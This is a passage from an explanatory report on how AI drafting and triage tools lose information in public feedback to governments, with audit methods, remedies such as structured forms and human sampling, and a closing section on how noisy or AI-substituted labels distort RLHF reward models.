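I = Σ p(s, r) · log₂[p(s, r) / (p(s) · p(r))]

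Here p(s, r) is the share of senders in one cell, and p(s) and p(r) are the shares in its row and column. The top left cell contributes 0.52 × log₂(0.52 / (0.55 × 0.665)), or 0.26 bits. All nine cells add up to 0.62 bits, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Without the record, uncertainty about the senders' positions is 1.44 bits, so the record removes about 43% of it.

This is much lower than 80% because labels can agree with senders without conveying any information. A clerk who marked every letter "oppose" without opening it would agree with 55% of senders. The county should still report both figures, because the number of bits would be the same if the system consistently swapped "support" and "oppose".

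The table doesn't show where the conditions disappeared, but staff can find out by reading the 54 letters from people whom the AI wrongly recorded as opponents. If a letter states the condition, triage lost it. Otherwise, the sender or a drafting AI left it out.

Staff can also check whether the AI's urgency ranking matches the answers about how much the outcome matters. Rare facts are harder to check, because the hospital cleaner who reported the faulty door has only an 8% chance of being among the 400.

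### Senders who don't answer

The margin of 4 points covers only random sampling error. If the county had to contact 1,000 people to get 400 answers, the agreement rate among all 1,000 could be from 32% to 92%, depending on how the 600 who didn't reply would have answered. The county would do better to contact 300 people and follow up by phone, perhaps with a small payment, until 250 had answered. The margin of error would rise to 5 points, but the range due to nonresponse would shrink from 60 points to 17.

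Unlike the Southern California agency that tried to verify its emails, the county also knows what the AI recorded for the people who didn't reply. If the AI recorded a larger share of them as supporters than of the people who replied, the county can give more weight to replies from recorded supporters. Weighting won't help if people reply because they feel the county ignored them, since their letters may be the ones the AI misread.

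### Keeping the answers private

People may speak more frankly to an interviewer than in a letter, so the audit can produce more sensitive data than the channel it examines. Removing names doesn't always conceal who spoke. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, an AI tool that summarizes comments from local government meetings, where speakers routinely give their names and home addresses. The tool hides the identities of members of the public, but anyone can still identify them by watching the meeting video.

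An audit of letters has the same weakness, because a detail such as a brother's dialysis can identify a family in a rural county. An outside auditor could store the answers under code numbers, give the county only totals, and merge any cell with very few people, such as the cell of two in the table above, with another cell. The auditor should also promise senders that their answers won't affect their case. Otherwise a tenant asked about his complaint might repeat the demands in his letter, in case the landlord is checking his story.

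### Senders with no settled preference

The audit treats a sender's answer as the truth, but some people have no fixed view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on this problem, although it focuses on people who rate AI answers. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and results can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

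Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, varying their wording and randomizing the order of the options. The county could call 100 of the 400 senders again two weeks later. If only 88 gave the same answer, even a perfect record of the letters would not match every interview, so 80% agreement between the record and the interviews would be closer to the best possible than it seems. The interviewer should ask the other 12 why their answers changed, since some may have learned something new.

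Consistent answers can still mislead. Someone who takes "Would you accept the closure?" to mean "Would you put up with it if it happened?" may say yes both times they are asked. Asking a few people to explain the question in their own words would reveal the different reading.

Now that letters take so little effort, a larger share of senders may be undecided. The county should therefore let people say they are undecided, and count a loss whenever the AI records an undecided person as a firm opponent.

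### Separating the channel's errors from who writes

Even a perfect record of the letters could misrepresent the county, because most residents never write. If a representative survey asks the same question, the county can separate the two problems. Suppose the survey finds the figures in the first column:

| Position | All residents | Senders' own answers | Senders as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
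| Oppose | 30% | 55% | 66.5% |
| Accept on a condition | 45% | 25% | 11.5% |
| Support | 25% | 20% | 22% |

Opposition in the record is 36.5 points higher than among residents. Differences between senders and other residents account for 25 of those points, and the channel accounts for the other 11.5. Better triage could correct only the 11.5 points that come from the channel. Officials might not want to correct the other 25, since the people who rely most on the bus have the most reason to write.

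Totals can look accurate when the individual records are wrong. The share of supporters is almost the same in the last two columns, but 14 of the 88 people recorded as supporters don't support the closure. Some people won't answer the survey either, and more of the people it reaches will never have thought about the route. No published study seems to have made this three-way comparison for a channel where AI both writes and reads the messages.

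### Test messages with known contents

The county can look for rare losses by writing its own test letters, much as Ghafouri and Ferrara did with their invented article about libraries. Each letter could contain a position, a condition, a reason and perhaps a safety hazard, sometimes at the end of a campaign's standard text. Staff would mix the test letters with old genuine ones and run the batch through a copy of the triage system. They should not submit the test letters to the live portal, because that would add forged comments to the public record.

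A few dozen tests can't show that a serious failure is rare. If the system catches the hazard in all 60 test letters, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. That limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 1% would take 300 letters with no misses. Letters written by staff are likely to be clearer than real ones, so the best test letters may be old ones whose senders have confirmed what they meant.

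The county can use the same setup for a matched-guise test. If style makes little difference, the system may be fair, or its decisions may not depend on the letters at all. For example, a system that refused every complaint would treat all styles equally. So the test also needs *positive controls*, which are changes to the letters that should affect the result.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest used drastic edits to the facts as controls. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the strengthened complaints than for the weakened ones. A milder change, multiplying every dollar amount by ten, made the two GPT models award money only 6 to 12 points more often. Nobody can tell whether that increase is too small, because a larger loss doesn't necessarily make the bank responsible. Priest acknowledges that the audit has no correct answers to compare with, so it can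 measure how sensitive the systems are but not how accurate. For the bus route, a useful mild control would be adding or removing the cleaner's condition about the last bus.

Staff should also submit some identical letters twice to see how much decisions vary between them. They should check that the restyled versions kept the facts, but software may not be reliable enough to do this. The two models Priest used agreed little more than they would by chance about which ordinary restyled complaints had changed in a way that mattered (a kappa of 0.16), although they flagged 99% and 98% of the deliberately altered complaints.

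### Working backwards from the summary

A detail can remain in a summary but be too vague to use. To test for this, the county can give people the summary of a letter, ask them what the sender wanted, and compare their guesses with the sender's own answer from the interviews. Another group should answer the same question after reading the full letter. If they can't tell what the sender wanted either, the letter itself was unclear.

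Readers should give probabilities, because someone who always guessed "oppose" would be right 55% of the time. The county can score the probabilities with the logarithmic scoring rule, which *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains. A reader's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer, and they can expect the best score only by giving their honest estimate.

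Suppose a reader who has seen the summary gives "oppose" an 80% chance, and the sender does oppose the closure. Without the summary, the reader could have given it 55%, so the gain is log₂(0.80 / 0.55), or 0.54 bits. If the sender would in fact accept the closure on a condition, and the reader gave that a 10% chance with the summary and 25% without it, the result is a loss of 1.32 bits. The average over many letters estimates how much information these readers can use from the summaries.

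Chatbots are poor stand-ins for people in judging the summaries, though they would be cheaper. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had 4,500 people each write an opinion and rate how well an AI summary represented it. When standard language models rated the same summaries, their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings. Only one person judged each item, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between people. Even so, an office would need to check an AI judge against ratings from its own senders before relying on it.

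### Scoring text without an answer key

Several research groups have used mutual information to evaluate text when nobody knows the right answer. Some of their methods could help an office that can't interview its senders.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, estimate how much of an AI-written text came from the person. If x is the person's input and y is the finished text, their measure is

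human contribution = I(x; y) / I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x)

I(y) is how surprising the text is, in bits, to a language model without the input, and I(y | x) is how surprising it is to one with the input. If a letter carries 1,000 bits of surprise without the sender's note and 800 with it, the sender contributed 20%. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 93% and one for creative writing scored 16%. Human judges agreed with the measure on 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts, although Xie and colleagues had selected pairs with clearly different scores.

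The measure would help detect padding, but it doesn't show whether the sender's message got through. A letter that repeated the whole note and added three pages of boilerplate would score low, although it had lost nothing. Adding the word "not" to an otherwise close copy of the note would reverse the sender's meaning but leave the score high.

Other methods compare two people's or systems' accounts of the same thing, an approach called *peer prediction*. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) gives the intuition that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, so informative answers help to predict other people's answers. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) applies peer prediction to reviews of scientific papers. Two reviews are first rewritten in a standard style, and a language model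 then measures how much reading one helps it to predict the other. Padding a review with empty sentences raised its score from a GPT-4o judge but not from this method.

In one version, a review earns no credit for information already in the paper's abstract. A county could treat a campaign's standard letter as the abstract. Two independent summaries of the cleaner's letter would then score well only if both included something from the lines she added.

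In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a simpler test that works with any chatbot. The chatbot is given two texts and labels them as coming from the same source or not. If it labels 90% of true pairs and 80% of false pairs correctly, the score is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.70. Guessing scores zero. The test still worked fairly well after deliberate attempts to game it, but they warn that it can fail if texts share details that don't matter. For example, a summary that gave the sender's street but not her opinion would be easy to match to her letter. Each false pair should therefore combine a summary with a letter from the same street that expresses a different opinion.

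People who check an AI's labels may just accept them. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure what people add beyond the AI. An office using it for triage would take all the letters that the AI labeled "oppose" and check whether two reviewers still agree about which of them are really conditional. Reviewers who copied the AI would give all these letters the same label, so their answers would add no information. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on people's preferences between AI answers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Given one genuine worker and one cheat, it scored the genuine worker higher about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a version that ignored the AI's answers. The method works best when the office knows which model the reviewers might be copying.

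Peer prediction rewards shared mistakes, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. If every summary leaves out the same condition, the summaries will predict each other very well. These methods can help an office choose between triage systems or notice a sudden change, but someone still has to ask the senders whether the summaries kept what they wanted to say.

### Testing drafting and triage together

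Testing each AI separately can't show what happens when a letter passes through both. For that, the county needs to compare four combinations.

It could recruit 800 riders and ask each one privately what they want before they write anything. It would then randomly assign half of them to write a letter alone and half to use a drafting AI. Staff and the triage AI would each process all 800 letters, without seeing each other's results. Suppose this is how often the final record matches what the rider wanted:

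| | Staff do the triage | AI does the triage |
|---|---|---|
| Rider writes alone | 74% | 80% |
| Rider uses AI | 78% | 68% |

Compared with using no AI, AI drafting alone improves the match by 4 points and AI triage alone by 6. If the two effects added up, using both would give 84%. The actual figure is 68%, 16 points lower. A county that had tested each system separately would have adopted both and ended up with a match 6 points worse than with no AI.

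With 400 letters in each cell, the margin of error on that 16-point figure is about 8 points, twice the margin for a single cell. A smaller study could easily miss the effect. Repeating the test with drafting and triage models from different companies would show whether the loss comes from mistakes that models in the same family share.

The county should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignore the AI. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 12 of the 55 people given a chatbot refused to let it write any of their essay. If such people were left out, the groups would no longer be random, and the test would compare people who like using AI with everyone else. Staff should also get no more time per letter than usual, or human triage will look better than it is.

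Unlike the audit of 400 senders, this experiment can detect a drafting AI that changes riders' minds, because riders state their position before writing. Asking them again afterwards would distinguish riders who changed their minds from those whose letters misrepresent them. But everyone in the experiment writes a letter, so it can't measure the benefit of hearing from people who would have stayed silent without AI.

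### Measures that are easier to collect

The variety of the letters is a poor guide to how much information they carry, though an office may be tempted to track it because it can be calculated from the text alone. If every opponent sent one standard sentence and every supporter sent another, the letters would have almost no variety, but the county would know which side each sender was on. A campaign that used AI to word 1,000 copies of one letter differently would add variety but no information.

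Scoring how similar each summary is to its letter in overall meaning is also unreliable. In the experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara, the similarity score fell only moderately even though about two-thirds of the marked details disappeared.

Sentiment scores change with the software people use. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) found that 41,331 AI summaries of news articles were generally accurate but contained less anger, fear and partisanship than the originals. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays, the revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. The two studies used different kinds of text and different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they show that an office's sentiment chart could rise or fall because constituents started using a drafting AI or staff bought a summarizer,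 even if opinion in the district stayed the same.

Asking senders whether they are satisfied can miss the problem too. In the essay experiment, people who relied heavily on the chatbot more often wrote essays that took no side, and they said the writing was less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written without AI. Only 27 people were heavy users, so the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Satisfaction also depends on the outcome. A rider whose bus route survives may be happy with the county even if it recorded her views badly.

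## Ways to preserve the signal

An audit can show a county whether its feedback channel loses information in drafting, in triage, or because too few people write, and each of these losses needs a different remedy.

### Keeping the sender's own words

The simplest remedy for losses in drafting is to send the original note with the letter. The mother who could accept the closure if her son still got to college by half past eight typed 21 words, and the chatbot turned them into 300. If 5,000 people sent notes and letters of those lengths, one person reading 250 words a minute could read all the notes in seven hours, compared with 100 hours for the letters. The county should keep the letters too, because a chatbot that asked good questions may have added facts that aren't in the note.

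A label saying that AI helped is a poor substitute for the original message. When Chen and Chen told a model that AI had polished the messages and asked it to judge what the original writers felt, it recovered only 6% of the lost information about hostility. Labels can also hurt the sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people treat a message labeled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, and suggests that showing the effort someone put in might work better.

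Attaching the note has drawbacks. People tell chatbots things they would not tell the recipient, so a tenant who mentioned that he was behind on his rent would need a chance to remove that. The note also shows the spelling and grammar mistakes that the chatbot corrected, and staff may think less of the sender for them. Once people know that officials read the notes, some will have AI polish those as well. No public body seems to have published a trial of the idea. Most people use a general chatbot that the institution doesn't control, so the practical version is probably a box on the form where they can say what they want in their own words.

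Some institutions try to influence the drafting instead. Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns residents in London that AI can "hide what really matters to you" and offers prompts to paste into a chatbot. One tells it to use only the information provided, and another asks it to keep the writer's tone. Chen and Chen tested similar requests on two small models:

| Request | Words changed by Qwen3-14B | Hostility information kept | Words changed by Llama 3.1 8B | Hostility information kept |
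|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar only | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, but keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

Asking for a grammar check was the safest choice with either model, while asking for the tone to be kept worked well with only one. Even so, a grammar check by Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. A grammar check also won't do much for someone who can't organize a complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, says that people's experiences are "best heard through their authentic voice", but also that AI helps some of them collect their thoughts.

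### Short fields for position, strength and facts

A form can ask for the most important information directly. For the bus route, it might offer four positions (oppose, support, accept on a condition, undecided), with a space for the condition. It could also ask how often the person rides and how many other people they know of who depend on the bus. Software can count a ticked box without interpreting prose, so these answers reach the county intact even if triage distorts the rest.

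Strength of feeling is harder to capture, because anyone can tick 10 out of 10. If the county is considering five cuts, it could ask each person to divide ten points among them. Someone who puts all ten on the bus has none left for the library. The points show which cut matters most to each person, but not whether one person cares more than another.

Noveck, the New Jersey AI strategist, recommended asking specific questions in her written testimony to the Committee on House Administration. She argued that asking "What do you think?" produces broad sentiment, while asking which provision affects a community, and how, produces knowledge officials can use. For committee hearings, she proposed a form with three fields: a question for the witness, why it matters, and any supporting evidence. Her evidence for this approach is mainly experience with projects such as Peer-to-Patent, which asked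 the public for earlier inventions that could affect a patent application. But patent examiners need a particular kind of fact, whereas a county often doesn't know which facts it is missing.

Every form therefore also needs an open comment box. The hospital cleaner could not have reported the bus's faulty door on a form that asked only about the closure.

### Letting senders check the record

The county could also show each sender what it recorded and ask whether it is correct. The mother would see "opposes closure" and could add her condition. Her correction would fix mistakes by either the drafting AI or the triage AI, because she compares the record with what she wants rather than with the chatbot's draft.

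In the invented audit of 400 senders, 80% of records matched what the sender wanted. The figure would rise to 90% if people corrected half of the wrong records, or 85% if they corrected a quarter. People may not check their records closely, though. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) studied students who used AI to write emails to their instructors. Some sent the text unchanged, others replaced a few sentences that didn't sound like them or suit the recipient, and none reworked the whole message.

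A button labeled "Yes, this is correct" would invite the same habit. The county would do better to ask people to choose their position again before it shows them the record. If the two differ, it should then ask which is right, and people whose views have changed could say so. The message would also alert some victims of forgery, if the forger had given the victims' real contact details.

Two British councils, Barnet and Bradford, already promise to contact people whose complaints are unclear, according to Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint*. But if a letter is clear and wrong, neither the sender nor the council will notice a problem. Barnet also warns that AI-assisted complaints may take longer, which penalizes people who need the help.

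### Human reading, links and escalation

People can read a random sample when they can't read every response. Noveck's testimony cites a British government estimate that a consultation with 30,000 responses took 25 analysts three months. At that rate, one analyst could read 400 randomly chosen responses in about a month, which would show the share of all responses taking each position to within about 5 percentage points.

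The sample can also correct the triage AI's totals. Suppose the AI labels 66% of all 5,000 letters as opposed. In the sample, it labels 67% as opposed, but people reading the same letters find only 58% opposed. The AI is overcounting by about 9 points, so the best estimate for all the letters is 57%. This works only if the readers don't see the AI's labels first and the sample comes from all the letters, not just those the AI ranked highest.

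Links from a summary to the original letters protect against a different error, attributing to people something they didn't say. After the Los Angeles wildfires, California collected thousands of accounts from residents, and organizers used AI to rewrite them as policy recommendations in a consistent format. If each recommendation links to the accounts behind it, an official can check whether the residents asked for it. But links can't reveal what a summary left out, because they start only from what it includes.

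Rare messages should have a separate route to a human reader. Brazil's Senate has begun using AI that flags novel or underrepresented views among the public's questions for hearings, according to Noveck's testimony. A county could similarly send a person any letter that fits no theme, mentions an injury or a danger, or sets a deadline. In the disability benefits consultation, reviewers found that 4.5% of responses fitted no theme. At that rate, 5,000 letters would include 225 that fitted no theme, which a person could read in under 23 hours at six minutes each. For campaign letters, the software should remove the standard text and pass on whatever the sender added, which would have preserved the cleaner's 40 words.

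Escalation still relies on software to detect what is unusual. The Financial Ombudsman Service warns that rigid triage at financial firms could filter out people whose vulnerabilities are complex or don't fit a standard category. It wants the regulator to make firms prove that their systems find such customers, and to strengthen people's ability to ask for a human review. Asking for a review helps only those who realize something went wrong, so the random sample should include letters the software classified as routine.

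### How governments have responded to high volume

If letters arrive faster than staff can handle them, an institution can try to receive fewer letters or process more of them. Schmitz and colleagues mapped both approaches in their study of agentic flooding. Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the study's 84 cases.

| Response | Share of cases | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
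| Add friction, such as fees, access limits or in-person appointments | 17% | Fast and proven | Deters poorer and less digitally skilled people |
| Redesign the service, for example with structured forms and identity checks | 15% | Can also make the service easier to use | Can take years and often needs new laws |
| Use AI tools in processing | 25% | Capacity can grow with demand | Legal limits, and dependence on suppliers |

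The redesigns so far have all been small, and most of the AI tools handle a single step, such as analyzing the sentiment of public comments. A fourth option is to make a successful request worth less, for example by cutting a benefit, but this makes little sense for opinions.

Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to contain most surges, but worry that governments will choose it because nothing else works as quickly. Friction is more likely to make people give up if they are poor or struggle with websites, so the remaining messages can be easier to process but less representative. A cap on the number of requests also doesn't stop a single 4,000-page submission. In Japan's energy consultation, the authorities blocked submissions by internet address, which could also shut out other people who share a connection.

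*When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organization TNO and Schmitz, suggests paying some benefits automatically so that nobody has to apply for them. A county can't remove the need for policy letters in the same way, because it can't know what residents think unless they tell it.

### What identity checks can and cannot fix

Requiring each resident to log in protects the count of people commenting, because the county can group several comments from one person and a forger can't use names from a marketing list. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services, partly because it allows an automatic limit per person.

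But knowing who sent a letter doesn't make it accurate. The mother could log in, prove that she lives in the county and still submit the letter that misstates her position. An identity check also doesn't show whether she read it, unless she has to approve the text separately.

Requiring people to prove who they are takes away their anonymity. A bus driver might report a dangerous door only if his employer can't trace the report to him. An outside service could check that he lives in the county and give officials only a single-use code, which would let them count him once without learning his name. But the details in his message might still identify him.

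Some people would be unable to log in. Representative Norma Torres told the Committee on House Administration that nearly one in three working Americans has very few digital skills. She said her office had encountered this problem when the Department of Veterans Affairs began requiring digital IDs in place of cards. An in-person or telephone alternative would help, but staff would have to run it.

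Concern about AI can become an argument against anonymity, as it did in Australia. In September 2025, the government introduced a bill to ban anonymous freedom-of-information requests and charge for some applications. It said that AI and Russian bots had enabled a mass of requests, but provided no evidence, according to Law Society Journal's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*. *No bots about it, government can't even identify if an FoI request* (Johnson, 2025) reported that officials admitted they couldn't identify requests from AI bots or say whether there were any. The government has since dropped the bill for lack of support in parliament, according to SBS.

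### Two British experiments with fees

In 2013 Britain introduced fees of £160 to £1,200 for taking a case to an employment tribunal. The number of claims fell by up to 70%, according to New Law Journal's *Tribunal fees get the push* (2017). Mondaq's *Supreme Court Quashes Employment Tribunal Fees* reports that the share of claims that succeeded was consistently lower than before. That share should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. Claims for small sums and for remedies other than money fell the most, according to Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court quashes employment tribunal fees regime*. Someone owed £200 has little reason to risk £160, even with a strong case. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in July 2017.

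In April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging the claims companies and law firms that bring cases for consumers. People who complain directly still pay nothing. During the first year, a representative paid £250 per case after ten free ones and got £175 back if the ombudsman upheld the complaint, so a winning case cost £75.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* reports that representatives brought about 78,000 fewer cases that year. The share of their cases that the ombudsman upheld rose from 25% to 37%, and direct complaints increased by 14%. These results look much better than those of the tribunal fees, but the fee may not explain all of them. The ombudsman also introduced a form that made representatives supply key information at the start, which could have improved the evidence. The financial regulator had also paused complaints about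 motor finance commission, a major source of work for representatives. Many of the year's cases were still open at the time of the review.

Later figures in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* (2026) show that the share of cases brought by representatives of all kinds, including family and friends, fell from 45% to 10% in a year. But the fee was already in force at the start of that year. The end of the motor finance surge probably accounts for much of the drop, since complaints about hire purchase, a common form of car finance, fell by 18,700 over the same period.

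Representatives told the ombudsman that the fee made them drop small claims as well as weak ones, and the arithmetic supports this. If a company keeps 30% of any award and has no other costs, it would expect to pay £206 in fees after refunds on a case with a 25% chance of success, so it would need an award of £2,750 to break even. With a 75% chance of success, it would need £528, so it would expect to lose money even on a strong claim for £300. Consumers can still complain directly for free, but some vulnerable people may not do so without help.

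A fee could work the same way for companies that submit complaints in bulk. It would be harder to justify for letters about policy, because no ruling shows which letters had merit and deserve a refund.

### Asking people instead of waiting for mail

All these measures cover only people who chose to write. A random-sample survey also reaches people who didn't, and a county that wants to know what residents think of the closure can learn more from surveying 1,000 of them than from reading 5,000 letters. But surveys are poor at finding small groups with a lot at stake. If 100 of a county's 50,000 residents rely on the bus, a survey of 1,000 would reach about two of them. The county should therefore also survey passengers on the bus and keep accepting letters.

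Deliberative town halls add discussion to random selection. Michael Neblo, an Ohio State political scientist, described them to the Committee on House Administration in December 2025. His team personally invites a random sample of a legislator's constituents to an online meeting to question the legislator about an issue. The team surveys the participants before the meeting and usually again about two weeks after it, along with a control group that did not attend.

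Neblo said that previously disengaged people prepare, attend and contribute more than those who already call the office, and that 94% of participants consider the forums very valuable for democracy. In the first round, people submitted more than 1,400 questions, and moderators did not have to remove any for being abusive. Two weeks after one bipartisan forum, participants' dislike of the other party relative to their own was as low as the public's had been 38 years earlier.

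Neblo compared the 94% with the 13% of citizens who trust Congress, but the two percentages come from different questions, and people who accept an invitation may be unusually keen. The results also don't show how much more accurately legislators understood their constituents afterwards. Since the forums change people's opinions, they show what constituents think after a discussion with their representative, which may differ from what the rest of the district thinks. Neblo said that legislators always gained trust, approval or votes from the forums, so those who take part have something to gain besides hearing from constituents.

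### Interviews conducted by AI

Most offices don't have time for town halls, but AI could make individual interviews much cheaper. *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a person or an AI. The interviews lasted about as long in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. Answers to individual questions were longer with human interviewers, though that difference could be due to chance. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions.

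More text doesn't necessarily contain more information about what someone wants. *AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes the extra text to how quickly the AI came up with questions, and says the results don't show that it can replace expert interviewers. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts. The AI was a small model, and a current one might do better. It ran on local computers, which would let a public body keep the answers private.

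*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a larger study, found that such interviews brought out considerations and arguments that a comprehensive standard questionnaire missed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes voice interviewers that can ask for a more precise answer when someone says "liberal" but the choices are "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal". The same technique could help preserve the mild positions that AI often turns into strong ones. However, the review found it unclear how good AI's own follow-up questions are.

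In Neblo's survey, 80% of citizens said chatbots were unacceptable for communicating with Congress about substantive matters. Participants in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, who knew they were talking to an AI, rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality. People may dislike the idea of talking to a chatbot more than the experience, or they may accept one in a research study but not as a substitute for their representative. An office could find out by offering both and recording who refuses the chatbot.

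### Who chooses the questions

Asking people directly gives the institution more control over what they can say than reading their letters does, because a letter writer can reject the institution's question. Suppose the county asks whether residents would prefer a reduced bus timetable or an on-demand shuttle. Even with a perfect sample and every answer recorded correctly, the county might never learn that most people want to keep the bus as it is.

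AI interviewers make this problem harder to see because the model chooses many of the questions during the conversation. If it tends to ask about the environment, emissions will come up in many interviews, which is a correlated error. *AI Conversational Interviewing* found that people answer differently by voice than by text, so a county that switched from one to the other might mistake the resulting change in answers for a shift in opinion.

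One safeguard is to let people who disagree with each other help write the questions. The county could read a sample of letters, draft the survey from them, and have both supporters and opponents of the closure review the wording. The county should offer "none of these" as an answer and ask at the end what else it should have asked. If an AI conducts the interviews, the county should also publish the AI's instructions and have people check some of the transcripts for leading questions.

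Brazil's Senate goes further by letting the public write the questions for hearings. Committee chairs still decide which to use, but senators responded to about 90% of them, according to Noveck's testimony. Letting the public set the agenda achieves little, however, if nobody with power has to respond. Madrid let residents propose anything on its participation website, but a proposal needed support from 1% of the population. The city enacted one of the more than 28,000 proposals that residents submitted in seven years.

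### Which remedies suit which channel

The most important parts of a complaint are the facts and the remedy the person wants, and the institution usually knows who is complaining. The landlord should ask the tenant for the facts and the remedy separately, then send him a short summary to correct before anyone acts on it. The landlord should also keep the tenant's original note on file, because the chatbot's letter left out his remark about the paint. Complaining should be free for the tenant, even if companies that submit complaints in bulk have to pay.

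With policy letters, an office must take more care to preserve the writer's conditions and strength of feeling, and it also has to know how many people it has heard from. The woman who wrote about the van could mark her position on a form and add her reasons in her own words. Her representative's office would confirm that she is a constituent, count her once, and link its mail report to her letter. Staff would read a random sample of letters and any unusual ones. Since most constituents never write, the office should check its impressions against a survey or a deliberative town hall before concluding what the district wants.

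Feedback forms rarely lead to a reply, so few people will come back to correct a mistake. The agency that runs the van could phone a random sample of riders every few months and ask them a few fixed questions. It would learn more about satisfaction this way than from many voluntary forms. It should still keep an anonymous form with an open box, and have a person read every message that might concern safety.

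## What this means for training AI on human feedback

The chatbots that draft and sort public feedback were themselves trained on human feedback. Developers ask people which of two answers is better and use their choices to train the next model. As with public feedback, people may have a chatbot help them choose, and developers use models to filter, label or summarize the choices before training on them. A mistake in this process can change how a model writes letters for everyone who uses it.

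### How comparisons train a reward model

Suppose a chatbot offers the mother who wrote about the 14 bus two drafts of her letter. Draft A keeps her condition that her son can still get to college by half past eight, and draft B leaves it out. She chooses A. The developer uses choices like hers from many people to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

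Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and training adjusts them to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If a share p of people chose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of zero, and a split of 80 to 20 gives a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. Developers often have only one judgment per pair, so the reward model learns general patterns across many pairs, such as whether people tend to choose the plainer draft.

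### Random mistakes and hidden AI answers

Suppose people prefer A 80% of the time, but 10% of the labels flip at random because people misread a draft or click the wrong button. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The gap between the scores falls by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05. A still scores higher, so training still pushes the chatbot toward drafts that keep the condition.

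Now suppose people prefer a plain draft to a polished one by 60 to 40. This time, 30% of the labels come from raters who let a model choose for them, and the model always picks the polished draft. The plain draft then wins only 42% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.6). The polished draft gets the higher score, so training pushes the chatbot toward the style most people didn't want.

| People who prefer the plain draft | Recorded share if 10% of labels flip at random | Recorded share if a model that always picks the polished draft supplies 30% of labels |
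|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 42% |
| 80% | 74% | 56% |
| 99% | 89% | 69% |

Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect at least half of the labels. They weaken strong preferences the most. A fall from 99% to 89%, for example, cuts the gap in scores by more than half. Substituted answers can reverse a mild preference, such as a 60–40 split, when they make up only 17% of the labels. Even if the model picked the polished draft only 80% of the time, the plain draft would still lose, with 48% of the labels.

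As with letters, collecting more labels fixes neither problem, and in the second case it makes the wrong answer look more certain. A developer who knew that 30% of the labels came from a model that always picked the polished draft could recover the true share by dividing 0.42 by 0.70 to get 0.60. But when raters don't say that they used a model, the developer doesn't know to divide by 0.70.

### Damage that the usual test misses

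To see what wrong labels do to actual reward models, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two of them on a public set of comparisons after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one. (The formula puts the halving point for an 80–20 preference at 22%.)

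Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it ranks the preferred answer first. In the smaller model, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the labels were wrong, because random errors shrink the gap between the two answers' scores long before they reverse the order. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice that the gap had shrunk.

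Labeling errors did much more harm on close calls than on clear ones. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate reversed 40% of the smaller model's rankings, compared with 23% for the easiest pairs. This makes hidden AI use a particular concern, since raters have the most reason to ask a chatbot when they can't decide between two drafts.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of a model's training labels were wrong, its picks were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the model trained on the corrupted labels gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. Its scores also depended more on answer length, which suggests that reward models rely on superficial features when the labels carry little information.

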